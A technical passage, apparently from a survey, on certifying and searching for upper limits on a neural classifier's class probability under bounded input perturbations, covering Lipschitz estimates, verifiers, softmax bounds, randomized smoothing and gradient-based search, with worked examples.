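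For the linear classifier with a starting probability of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.95, s(x) is 0.35. The probability changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, so the theorem guarantees a radius of 0.35/5 = 0.07. The true reach radius is 0.127, so the guarantee covers only 55% of the safe distance.

The loss comes from applying the steepest slope, which the probability has only at 0.50, to the whole climb from 0.60 to 0.95. The slope is 4.8 at the start of the climb and less than 1 at the end, and its average is about 2.8. The loss grows with the threshold:

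| Threshold | Radius with a slope of 5 | True reach radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| 0.95 | 0.070 | 0.127 |
| 0.99 | 0.078 | 0.210 |

From a start of 0.60 the guaranteed radius can never exceed 0.08, whatever the threshold, because the probability has only 0.40 left to gain.

DeepQuant could avoid this loss without changing its theorem. The property s can be any expression computed from the network's outputs, including the room left on the log-odds scale, where the bound is exact for the linear classifier. Xu and colleagues instead used plain probabilities to define s for reachability.

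### Searching for the steepest change

To find Q, DeepQuant minimizes the inverse rate, ‖x̂ − x‖ / |s(x̂) − s(x)|, over the ball. It uses mesh adaptive direct search, a general method for optimizing a function that one can evaluate but not differentiate. The search keeps track of the best input found so far and of a grid, the mesh, whose spacing changes as the search proceeds. Each round has up to two stages:

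1. In the search stage, the tool evaluates a batch of points on the current mesh. Any strategy may choose them.
2. If none of them improves on the best input, the poll stage tries points around that input, in directions built from single-pixel steps up and down.

If either stage finds an improvement, the new point becomes the best input, and the mesh spacing stays the same or grows. If neither does, the spacing shrinks and the next round uses a finer mesh around the same input. The search ends when it reaches its evaluation limit or the poll steps become smaller than a millionth.

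This procedure suits the L∞ norm, where the ball only sets a lowest and highest value for each pixel. For L1 and L2, DeepQuant adds a penalty that keeps the search inside the ball, and repeats the search with adjusted penalties. Because the points in a batch don't depend on each other, a graphics processor can run the network on all of them at once. Xu and colleagues report that this made evaluating a 16-layer digit classifier on 1,000 images 25 times faster.

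DeepQuant uses only the network's outputs, so it works with any kind of layer and needs no access to the weights. The poll stage guarantees that the search converges, but only to a point where small steps bring no further improvement to first order. A much steeper change may exist elsewhere in the ball.

### The reachability experiment

Xu and colleagues compared DeepQuant with three other tools on ten small networks with two to five inputs, each between 0 and 10. Six networks used ReLUs, and four used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. SHERLOCK and Reluplex, which encodes the network as a list of constraints for a logic solver, cannot handle tanh. The times below are in seconds, for a result within 0.01 of the correct one.

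| Network (layers × neurons) | Inputs | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO | DeepQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 1 × 100 | 2 | 1.9 | 115 | 0.4 | 1.80 |
| ReLU, 1 × 200 | 2 | 2.4 | 838 | 1.0 | 1.56 |
| ReLU, 1 × 500 | 2 | 17.8 | timeout | 6.8 | 1.21 |
| ReLU, 1 × 500 | 2 | 7.6 | timeout | 5.3 | 1.26 |
| ReLU, 1 × 1000 | 2 | 477.8 | timeout | 1.8 | 1.21 |
| ReLU, 6 × 250 | 2 | 588.4 | timeout | 15.1 | 2.81 |
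| tanh, 6 × 250 | 2 | – | – | 14.8 | 2.93 |
| tanh, 6 × 250 | 3 | – | – | 58.7 | 8.92 |
| tanh, 6 × 250 | 4 | – | – | 394.1 | 20.94 |
| tanh, 6 × 250 | 5 | – | – | 2,680.4 | 129.81 |

DeepQuant was about 20 times faster than DeepGO on the five-input network, and slower on the two smallest ones. Both ran on the same model of laptop processor with 16 GB of memory. The times for SHERLOCK and Reluplex come from a workstation with 23 cores and 63 GB, so those two tools had the hardware advantage. Apparently nobody reran them for the comparison, since all twelve of their entries match those that Ruan and colleagues printed in 2018, which came from the original SHERLOCK paper.

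The speed comparison is less informative than it looks because SHERLOCK spends much of its time proving that no output lies outside its interval, and DeepQuant does not prove this. A search without bounds also gives no measure of its distance from the correct answer. Measuring the time to reach an error of 0.01 therefore requires already knowing that answer, and the paper does not name the reference values it used.

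DeepGO's time rose by a factor of 4 to 7 with each added input. DeepQuant's rose by factors of 3.0, 2.3 and 6.2, so its last increase was nearly as large as DeepGO's. Four networks are too few to show whether this growth continues, but they give little reason to expect the result to hold for images with hundreds of pixels.

The experiment may not have tested the safe radius. The other tools compute output ranges, so DeepQuant presumably computed one here too. Ruan and colleagues also describe the data for the six ReLU networks as functions with two inputs and one output, which means those networks have no class probabilities.

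Xu and colleagues tested robustness and uncertainty on images, but not reachability. They measured how fast the gap between two class probabilities can shrink on digits, small photographs and one larger photograph. On the larger photograph, they allowed changes to a square of 50 × 50 pixels and compared five well-known classifiers of up to 101 layers. They also searched for images on which the probabilities are nearly equal. The description of the public code repository, TrustAI's *DeepQuant*, lists only the ReLU and tanh networks in the "Decision Reachability" folder, which is consistent with the absence of reachability tests on images.

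### What happens when the search misses the steepest point

The theorem requires the true Q. A search can underestimate Q but never overestimate it, because every rate it finds occurs in the ball. Dividing s(x) by too small a number gives too large a radius. For the linear classifier, a search that found no rate above 2.5 would return a radius of 0.14, although the probability reaches 0.95 at 0.127. DeepQuant's radius is therefore an estimate rather than a certificate, even though the paper describes it as conservative.

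In high dimensions the error can be large. Suppose the linear classifier has 784 pixels, each with an absolute weight of about 0.026, and ignore the limits at 0 and 1. A random perturbation within an L∞ distance of 0.3 moves about half of the pixels the wrong way, so most of the effects cancel out. It typically changes the log-odds by about 0.12, while the worst perturbation changes them by 6. Even the best of a million random samples would change them by only about 0.6, giving a Q of about 0.5 instead of 4.95. The computed radius would then be 0.7, which is larger than 0.3, so the theorem's guarantee would seem to cover the whole ball.

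A guided search does much better than this, and Xu and colleagues have some evidence that theirs, DeepQuant, does. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, DeepQuant nearly matched DeepGO's values with about 2,000 runs instead of 13,000. Half a million random samples gave a worse result. But DeepGO, which supplied the reference values, has its own problem with estimated slopes. For digits, DeepGO was too slow to supply a reference, so DeepQuant was compared only with a million random samples. It found steeper changes than random sampling did, but that is little evidence of how close it came to the steepest.

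Researchers had already argued over this problem with CLEVER, which estimates the largest slope around x by sampling slopes at random points and fitting a statistical model of extreme values to them. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Some networks have almost zero gradients near ordinary inputs even though adversarial examples lie close by, so the sampled slopes are too small and the estimated safe distance is too large.

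*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER works on the raw scores, where softmax cannot flatten the slopes, and that its many random samples are likely to include points outside the flat region. Because the samples are only likely to include such points, the reply concedes Goodfellow's main point. DeepQuant cannot use the first argument because its reachability property uses probabilities. If the linear classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.0001, the slope of that probability is only about 0.002, although it reaches 5 farther away. A search that starts in such a flat region has little to guide it. However, DeepQuant can handle layers that have no usable gradient, which the reply names as the remaining difficulty for CLEVER.

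High confidence at x doesn't rule out a steep slope nearby either. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) presents a theorem that a two-class classifier can have an arbitrarily large lead and an arbitrarily small training loss at a point and still have an arbitrarily large local Lipschitz constant.

Even a perfect search for Q need not produce a reachability example, because it returns the point where the probability changes most per unit of distance from x. For the linear classifier, that point is 0.031 away from x, and the probability of "cat" falls from 0.60 to 0.45 there. Q uses an absolute value, so it counts falls as well as rises, and the fall is slightly steeper because it passes through 0.50. Counting only rises would still be enough for the theorem and would improve the radius from 0.071 to 0.073. But the search would then return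 a point right next to x, where the probability is barely above 0.60. Xu and colleagues similarly note that their images show where the gap between two classes shrinks fastest and are not the same as adversarial examples.

### Slope limits that come with a proof

A certificate needs an upper bound on the slope, which has to come from the network's weights rather than from samples. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' largest stretching factors. It is usually far too high, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the direction the next layer stretches most. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, reports that if these directions were independent and random and the layers very wide, the product would be too large by a factor of about π for each layer after the first. For ten layers, that is a factor of about 30,000. In trained networks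 the directions are not independent, so the actual factor will differ.

Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all networks. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that exact local methods work only for small networks. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) says that bound propagation, combined with splitting the problem into cases, gives nearly exact results on somewhat larger ones. Work on sampling also continues, as in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (2025), but sampling alone does not produce a certificate.

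LipSDP, a method from 2019, uses the fact that the slope of an activation function such as ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. It combines this fact with the weights of all layers in one large optimization problem over matrices. Its bounds are much tighter than the product, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes severe difficulties with deep and wide networks. A successor, ECLipsE, splits the problem into one small problem per layer. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth, and its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's.

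LipSDP and ECLipsE both bound the slope over all possible inputs. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) adapted the layer-by-layer approach to a ball around one input. At each layer, their method first bounds the range of each neuron's input while the network's input stays in the ball. A ReLU whose input stays positive has a slope of exactly 1, and one whose input stays negative has a slope of 0. The method uses these narrower slope ranges to solve the small problem for that layer, then passes the result to the next layer. The final number is a proven upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant under L2.

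The local bound can be far smaller than the product of stretching factors when the ball is small. For a randomly generated network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the product was about 3 × 10¹⁰. The slope at the centre of the ball was 0.0015, and the local bound was close to that value when the radius was down to 1/25. Random networks of this kind are extremely flat, so trained classifiers are a more realistic test. Xu and Sivaranjani had trained a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons to have small slopes, and its product was 236. The local bounds gave certified radii for the label on average 6.14 times as large as those from the product.

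The log-odds bound from the previous section converts such numbers into limits on confidence. If the vector of scores moves by at most 236 per unit of L2 distance, the log-odds of a class move by at most √2 × 236 = 334. Raising a probability from 0.60 to 0.95 increases the log-odds by 2.539, so it takes a perturbation of at least 2.539/334 = 0.0076. If the local bound for a picture is lower by a factor of 6.14, the minimum rises to 0.047. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that size could change one pixel by 12 brightness steps, or all 784 pixels by less than half a step each.

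The largest networks in these tests had only five inputs and 70 layers of 120 neurons, or about 8,400 neurons. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks, the usual types for photographs, to future work. DeepQuant ran on photograph classifiers with millions of neurons, but without a proven limit on the slope.

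## Proving an upper limit on the probability

A verifier is a program that proves statements about all inputs in a region at once. To prove that the peak probability M_j(r) is below a threshold τ, it searches for a counterexample: an input within distance r of x for which the classifier gives class j a probability of at least τ. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, M_j(r) is below τ. If it finds one, that input is a candidate reachability example. DeepGO can prove this limit only with a true Lipschitz constant. Most other verifiers don't need one because they work through the network's weights layer by layer.

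### Exact encodings

An exact verifier turns the search into a set of constraints. An L∞ norm ball sets a lowest and a highest value for each input number, and every weighted sum in the network becomes a linear equation. Each ReLU is piecewise linear, with two cases. If v is the weighted sum that enters the ReLU and y is its output, then either v ≥ 0 and y = v, or v ≤ 0 and y = 0.

SMT solvers (for "satisfiability modulo theories") combine a logical search over such either-or choices with a solver for linear inequalities. Reluplex works this way, and so does its successor, Marabou. Mixed-integer programming expresses the choice with a switch c that can only be 0 or 1. If v must lie between a negative number l and a positive number h, the constraints are

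y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ h·c, y ≤ v − l(1 − c)

Setting c = 1 forces y = v, and setting c = 0 forces y = 0.

With two classes, the threshold adds one more linear constraint, because f_j ≥ τ exactly when z_j exceeds the other score by at least log(τ/(1 − τ)). With more classes, the condition is no longer linear, but a linear test can still prove an upper limit. The log-odds of class j never exceed the difference between z_j and the highest other score, so f_j ≥ τ requires z_j to exceed every other score by at least log(τ/(1 − τ)). If no input in the ball meets this requirement, M_j(r) is below τ. If the solver finds an input that does, running the network on it shows whether f_j reaches τ. If f_j is below τ for that input, the test doesn't determine whether another input in the ball reaches τ.

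Each run checks only one threshold, τ. The verifier can find the peak by bisecting on τ. For the cat picture, the peak lies between 0.60 and 1, and seven runs narrow that range to a width of about 0.003.

Proving a limit is difficult because there can be so many cases. Each ReLU that could be in either mode doubles the number of combinations, so 50 of them allow about 10¹⁵. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but the problem is NP-complete, so some networks can still take too long.

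### Bounding a small layer

Cheaper methods calculate a range that must contain the output, without insisting that the range be exact. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how they work. The inputs may change by d₁ and d₂, each between −0.1 and 0.1. The hidden neurons compute

v₁ = 10d₁ + 10d₂, y₁ = max(0, v₁)

v₂ = 10d₁ − 10d₂, y₂ = max(0, v₂)

and the scores are z_cat = 0.405 + 2y₁ + y₂ and z_dog = y₁. The log-odds of "cat" are the difference of the scores, 0.405 + y₁ + y₂. Without any change to the inputs they are 0.405, which is the usual probability of 0.60.

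Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. Both v₁ and v₂ lie between −2 and 2, so y₁ and y₂ lie between 0 and 2. The log-odds are then at most 4.405, which limits the probability to 0.988. But y₁ and y₂ can't both be 2, because y₁ reaches 2 only when d₁ and d₂ are both 0.1, and y₂ is 0 at that input. The intervals don't capture this because they ignore that both neurons depend on the same inputs.

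Linear bound propagation keeps that information by bounding each neuron with a formula in the inputs. Between −2 and 2, the graph of a ReLU lies on or below the straight line that joins its end points, so y₁ ≤ 1 + v₁/2 and y₂ ≤ 1 + v₂/2. Adding these gives

0.405 + y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2.405 + (v₁ + v₂)/2 = 2.405 + 10d₁

because d₂ cancels. The right-hand side is at most 3.405, which limits the probability to 0.968. This proves that "cat" stays below 0.97, but not that it stays below 0.95.

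To tighten the limit, the verifier can split the problem into cases, which is called branch and bound. If v₁ ≤ 0, then y₁ = 0 and the linear bound on y₂ gives log-odds of at most 2.405. If v₁ ≥ 0, then y₁ = v₁, but the same bound only limits the log-odds to 3.405, so the verifier splits this case by the sign of v₂. The log-odds are 0.405 + v₁ if v₂ ≤ 0 and 0.405 + 20d₁ if v₂ ≥ 0, and both are at most 2.405.

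| Method | Highest log-odds | Limit on "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4.405 | 0.988 |
| Linear bounds | 3.405 | 0.968 |
| Linear bounds with splitting | 2.405 | 0.917 |

The last limit is exact, since the network reaches it at d₁ = d₂ = 0.1. With enough splitting, a verifier of this kind can match an exact solver on any ReLU network, but the number of cases may again grow exponentially.

Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, keep track of the shared inputs with zonotopes. Every point in a zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. All neurons use the same multipliers, so weighted sums of neurons stay exact. ReLUs bend the shape, so the method cuts it into pieces. In one of their examples, the centre is (6, 1) and the directions are (3, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 0.5). The first coordinate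 runs from 1 to 11, so the ReLU doesn't change it. The second runs from −2.5 to 4.5, so the method encloses the parts above and below zero in separate zonotopes.

They also construct inner approximations, which are sets that contain only outputs the network can produce. An outer approximation can prove that a probability stays below 0.95, and an inner one can prove that some allowed input raises it to 0.95 or higher.

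### From scores to a probability

Kopetzki and Günnemann work only with the raw scores, as most verification work does. Putting the highest possible score for class j and the lowest possible scores for its rivals into softmax gives a valid upper limit on the probability of class j, but often a loose one. In the small network, the exact maximum of z_cat is 4.405 and the exact minimum of z_dog is 0, so the limit is 0.988, although the true peak is 0.917. The limit is loose because the two extremes occur at different inputs; when z_cat is 4.405, z_dog is 2.

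With two classes, the verifier can avoid this by bounding the difference of the scores directly. With more classes, even exact bounds on all the differences can give a limit on the probability that is too loose. Suppose that "cat" leads "dog" by 1 + t and "fox" by 1 − t, where the perturbation can move t anywhere between −1 and 1. Each lead can reach 2, so bounding them separately gives an upper limit of 0.787 on the probability of "cat". But one lead shrinks as the other grows, so the highest probability "cat" can actually reach is 0.576, at t = 0.

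Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, derive limits that take such connections into account. They write the probability as f_j = 1/q, where

q = 1 + Σ_{k≠j} exp(z_k − z_j)

Bounds on the score differences give constant lower and upper limits on f_j, p_lo and p_hi, which are 0.333 and 0.787 in the example. Within this range, Wei and colleagues look for an upper limit that varies with the scores and is concave, meaning that its graph curves downward. Linear bounds on the rest of the network define a convex region of possible scores. A solver can reliably find the maximum of a concave function over such a region because any local maximum is also the global maximum.

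The function 1/q is not itself concave in the scores. One remedy is to replace the curve 1/q with the straight line between its end values, which gives the exponential-reciprocal limit:

f_j ≤ p_hi + p_lo − p_hi · p_lo · q

The other remedy writes f_j as exp(−log q) and replaces the outer exponential with a straight line. This gives the log-sum-exp limit:

f_j ≤ p_lo + (p_hi − p_lo) · (−log q − log p_lo) / (log p_hi − log p_lo)

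Wei and colleagues prove that the log-sum-exp limit is never looser than the exponential-reciprocal limit, which is never looser than the linear limit from earlier work. In the three-class example, if the verifier knows exactly how the two leads are connected, the limits are as follows.

| Limit | Highest value for "cat" |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.787 |
| Linear | 0.755 |
| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.665 |
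| Log-sum-exp | 0.622 |
| True peak | 0.576 |

In tests on artificial scores, for a class with a low probability, the linear limit was at least ten times as far from the true value as the constant limit. The log-sum-exp limit had roughly half the gap of the exponential-reciprocal limit.

Someone who needs only the maximum of one class probability can get an even tighter limit by minimizing q, since the probability is 1/q. Because q is convex, a solver can find its minimum without replacing any curve with a line. In the example, this gives a limit of 0.576. The limits of Wei and colleagues are more useful when the probability is used in a further calculation, such as an average over several networks.

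They tested that case with ensembles of five networks whose probabilities they averaged. They bounded the worst Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest). For handwritten digits, the average score without perturbation was 0.048. With perturbations of up to 4/256, the average upper bound was 0.417 using the linear limits and 0.403 using the new ones. This improvement is small, and the running time rose from 11 to about 92 seconds per image, though they used a general-purpose solver that wasn't tuned for the task.

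The gain was larger for networks with softmax in their inner layers, as in transformers. A loose softmax limit matters more in those layers because later layers can magnify the looseness. For one digit classifier of this kind, linear versions of the new limits raised the share of images with a certified label from 30.0% to 71.6% at a perturbation of 5/256.

### What verifiers managed in 2025 and 2026

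VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs verifiers on the same tasks with hardware of equal cost. α,β-CROWN, which won in both years, combines linear bounds with splitting on a graphics processor and adjusts the slopes of the bounds to make the final limit as tight as possible. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a new feature of α,β-CROWN that discards parts of the region already proven safe. The tool's developers reported that this cut the total running time by more than half on one type of control problem.

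The 2026 competition had 3,373 tasks in its regular track. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, searched for counterexamples and then tried linear bounds without splitting. It produced only 544 proofs, which suggests that splitting accounts for a large share of the proofs. The comparison is not entirely fair, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer benchmarks.

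The 94% applies to the competition's benchmarks, not to everything people might want to verify about real networks. Competitors propose and vote on the benchmarks, and many of the networks are small, including the 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The two image transformers have two and three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The competition also includes VGG16, a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, but has only 18 tasks for it, some of which change a single pixel.

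Even the best tool can fail on networks trained to be easy to certify. For a new benchmark, one of the organizers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 tasks from six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, and it left 2,994 undecided. On the hardest network, a wide CIFAR-10 classifier with perturbations of up to 2/255, it left 14% undecided. That network classified 85% of the unperturbed images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified the correct label for 60%.

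A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. One entry, Agate, had 955 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, mostly because of a late programming error. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results, and α,β-CROWN had one. Rounding is also a problem because the theory assumes exact arithmetic, which computers do not use. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

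None of the benchmarks they describe requires proving an upper limit on a class probability. Most test whether a label can change or an output can leave a stated range. The closest tests whether an object detector keeps at least one correct box with a confidence score above a threshold, which checks for a fall in confidence rather than a rise. The tools could still handle the question. Some benchmark designers add layers that compute the quantity they care about, and someone could add a layer for the log-odds in the same way. VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's new format for specifying tasks, also allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one task.

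### Limits that hold for every input

The limits so far apply around a single input. Athavale and colleagues instead verify for the whole network that no input classified with confidence above κ can change its label within a distance r. The verifier joins two copies of the network and searches for two inputs within r of each other that have different labels, at least one of them classified with confidence above κ.

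If κ is at least one half, this property also limits how high the probability of any class other than the predicted one can rise. If a perturbation within r raised such a probability above κ, the perturbed input would have a confident label that changed when the perturbation was undone. The property rules this out, so M_j(r) is at most κ for every input and every class j other than the predicted one. But the property sets no limit on the predicted class. A network could satisfy it with κ = 0.75, and the probability of "cat" could still rise from 0.60 to 0.95 on an input already classified as "cat".

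Marabou accepts only functions made of straight pieces, so Athavale and colleagues replace softmax with an S-shaped curve of 35 straight pieces, applied to each class's lead over its strongest rival. They prove that the approximate confidence falls short of the true one by at most

(m − 2) / (√(m − 1) + 1)² + 2δ

where m is the number of classes and δ is the error of the straight pieces. With their δ of 0.005, this is 0.01 for two classes, 0.34 for five and 0.51 for ten. To cover true confidences above 0.95 with ten classes, they would have to prove the property for approximate confidences above 0.44, but their theorem applies only above one half. In practice the method suits networks with few classes.

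They tested it on networks of up to 50 neurons that classify people from tables of personal data. For a network that predicts credit risk, the verifier found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.70 and proved the property for thresholds above 0.75. For three other networks, it proved the property for all confidences above 0.5 in under a minute. They also checked whether changing a person's ethnicity could flip a confident prediction about reoffending. The verifier found that it could at a confidence above 0.99, and took almost three hours to prove that it could not above 0.999. The same tool can search by bisection on κ for the lowest threshold at which the property holds.

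Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, compute that lowest threshold with mixed-integer programming. Their tool, VHAGaR, gives a lower and an upper bound on the threshold and narrows the gap between them as it runs. They define confidence as the highest raw score minus the second highest, so with more than two classes their threshold does not correspond to a single probability.

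After three hours, the average gap between VHAGaR's bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. A gap of 1.9 is still a factor of 6.7 in the odds against the strongest rival class. In one test on handwritten digits, the goal was to find how confident a network must be that an image is a "2" before a black square of 3 × 3 pixels in the middle can no longer change its answer to "3". VHAGaR found the exact threshold. Sampling gave a threshold only a third as high, so someone who relied on it would have trusted predictions that the square can still change.

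These thresholds must hold for every possible image, including meaningless noise, so a network might be safe on real images at much lower confidence. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) continues research on such properties by applying case splitting to global robustness.

### Averaging over noise

Exact methods and linear bounds work poorly on classifiers for large photographs. Randomized smoothing can handle these classifiers because it certifies a different network. Kumar and colleagues average the original network's class probabilities over noisy copies of an input x, rather than counting the labels it predicts for them. The result is the output of the averaged network. The noise added to each input number is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s.

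Let p be the averaged probability of class j at x, and let Φ be the distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ(a) is the chance of a value below a. Kumar and colleagues prove that within an L2 distance R, the averaged probability is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/s)

It therefore cannot reach τ within a distance of

s · (Φ⁻¹(τ) − Φ⁻¹(p))

With s = 0.25, p = 0.60 and τ = 0.95, this is 0.25 × (1.645 − 0.253) = 0.348.

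The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and a perturbation of size R moves the cloud by R. In the worst case, the original network gives "cat" a probability of 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, with 60% of the cloud on the "cat" side. Moving the cloud 0.348 further into that side, perpendicular to the boundary, raises the share to 95%. No other network with the same average probability of "cat" can gain more from a move of that size.

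Because p is an average over infinitely many copies, it has to be estimated from a sample. With 100,000 copies and an allowed failure probability of 0.001, the true average could be as much as 0.006 higher than the measured one, which reduces the distance from 0.348 to 0.344. Sampling limits confidence in the guarantee to 99.9%, but the guarantee covers every perturbation within that distance.

The worst case assumes that the copies score either 0 or 1. Kumar and colleagues point out that the sample usually contradicts this. If every copy gives the predicted class 0.55, then the average will stay at 0.55 however far the input moves. They therefore record the whole distribution of scores. For chosen levels c₁ < … < c_n, let P_i be an upper limit on the share of copies that score at least c_i. The averaged probability within distance R is then at most

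c₁ + (c₂ − c₁) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(P₁) + R/s) + … + (1 − c_n) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_n) + R/s)

Suppose the average is 0.60 and none of the 100,000 copies reaches 0.70. Allowing for sampling error, at most 0.62% of all possible copies reach 0.70. With the single level c₁ = 0.70, the limit becomes 0.70 + 0.30 · Φ(−2.50 + R/0.25), which stays below 0.95 up to a distance of 0.87. This is about two and a half times the distance that can be guaranteed from the average alone.

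Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 100,000 copies per image and noise widths of 0.25 and 0.50. They counted the correctly labeled images whose confidence provably stays above a threshold. Using the distribution clearly raised this count, for example at a radius of 0.25. These experiments cover the lower limit on confidence. The paper also proves the upper limit, which rules out reachability examples, but reports no measurements of it.

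The certificate applies only to the averaged network. The original network's probability for "cat" could still jump to 0.99 at a point very close to x, and the average would hardly change if the region where it jumps is small. Someone who wants the guarantee has to use the averaged network, which takes many runs per prediction.

### Limits for most perturbations

Some networks, such as segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image, are too large for proofs about every perturbation, but their users want more than an average result. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) use a weaker guarantee for segmentation networks in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*. They choose a probability distribution over the allowed perturbations and compute a set that contains the network's output for nearly all perturbations drawn from that distribution.

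The upper limit comes from conformal inference, which needs no knowledge of the network's structure. For a single class probability, the method draws m random perturbations, runs the network on each and sorts the resulting probabilities. The ℓ-th smallest is the upper limit. Under a new random perturbation, the class probability stays within this limit with a probability above 1 − ε, and the confidence in that statement depends on m, ℓ and ε. If the limit is the largest of the m results, the confidence is 1 − (1 − ε)^m. With 10,000 perturbations and ε = 0.001, it is 99.995%.

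A segmentation network outputs a score for every class at every pixel, and limiting each score separately would produce a box that is much too large. An earlier paper from the same group, *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, addressed this by training a small network to imitate the large one. A standard verifier computes the possible outputs of the small network, and conformal inference adds a margin for the difference between the two networks. This worked only when the perturbation changed a few pixels, because otherwise the verifier ran out of time or memory.

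The newer method replaces the small network with a "clipping block", which encloses sampled outputs in a convex shape. Conformal inference again supplies the margin. The method needs no extra training and allows changes to the whole image. Hashemi and colleagues tested it on street scenes and medical images, and report much less conservative guarantees than those of earlier methods.

The linear classifier with 784 pixels from the previous section shows how far such a guarantee can be from the worst case. Among 10,000 random perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, the highest probability for "cat" would typically be about 0.71, up from 0.60. Conformal inference would correctly certify that at least 99.9% of random perturbations stay below that level. The worst perturbation within the same 0.3 limit raises the probability to 0.998.

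## Searching for perturbations that raise confidence

A search looks in the norm ball for an input that makes f_j as high as possible. The value it finds is a lower bound on the peak probability M_j(r), whereas a proof gives an upper bound. If the search finds an input at which f_j is 0.95, the peak is at least 0.95, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once on that input. If it finds nothing above 0.70, the peak could still be 0.99.

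Someone who has the network's weights can use projected gradient ascent. Under L∞ it has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of f_j, which gives the rate at which f_j changes with each input number.
2. Move every input number by a small fixed step, up where the rate is positive and down where it is negative.
3. If a number is now more than r from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, move it back to the nearest allowed value.
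4. Repeat, and keep the best input found so far.

For a linear classifier, one step of size r reaches the exact peak, because the best direction is the same everywhere. In a network with ReLUs the search can stall. The two-input network from the previous section has log-odds for "cat" of

0.405 + max(0, 10d₁ + 10d₂) + max(0, 10d₁ − 10d₂)

and a peak of 0.917 when d₁ and d₂ may each change by up to 0.1. At the original picture both ReLUs receive exactly 0, and common software treats the slope of a ReLU as 0 there. A search that starts at the original picture therefore never moves, and returns 0.60. Random starting points help. Both ReLUs are off in a quarter of the ball, so a random start fails one time in four, and ten random starts all fail about once in a million. But nobody knows in advance how large the flat regions of a real network are.

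A search can also work without access to the weights if it can run the network and read its output. Square Attack, a widely used method of this kind, changes a randomly placed square of pixels, keeps the change if the score improves, and tries another square.

Some searches also require the predicted label to stay the same. When a search tries to raise confidence in the predicted class, this condition matters only while that confidence is below one half, because a class with confidence above one half is always the predicted label.

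### Why random noise rarely finds them

Testing a network with random noise can make it look far more stable than it is. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call this the "paradox of apparent stability". They trained a separate network to tell apart each pair of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and used gradients to find small perturbations that changed the label. Where they found one, they also applied 2,000 random perturbations to the image that were 1, 2, 5 or 10 times as large under L2. Hardly any changed the label, even when the noise made an aeroplane hard for a person to recognize.

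They explain the paradox with a simple model. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, the centres of the balls are 2ε apart, and the classifier's boundary is a flat surface halfway between them. If the points are spread evenly over the balls, a perturbation drawn at random from a ball of radius δ leads to a wrong label with a probability of at most

(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2)

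A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 input numbers. With that many dimensions and ε = 0.05, nearly every point lies about 0.05 from the boundary, so a perturbation of length 0.1 straight towards the boundary changes the label of almost any point. The formula gives a probability below two in a billion that a random perturbation of length up to 2.5 changes the label.

A random perturbation of length 2.5 is unlikely to change the label, because only the part that points towards the boundary has any effect. The perturbation spreads its length over all n = 196,608 directions, so the part in any one direction is typically 2.5/√196,608, or about 0.006. The label changes only if the part towards the boundary exceeds about 0.05.

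Sutton and colleagues measured changes of label, not confidence, but the geometry is the same for log-odds. In the linear classifier with 784 pixels, the worst perturbation moved the log-odds about 50 times as far as typical noise with the same L∞ limit. Noise with a fixed L∞ limit can still do harm as images grow, because the changes per pixel add up to a greater L2 length, but it remains much weaker than a directed search. Adding noise during training left the networks about as easy to attack and sharply reduced their accuracy.

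### Making the wrong answers the most confident

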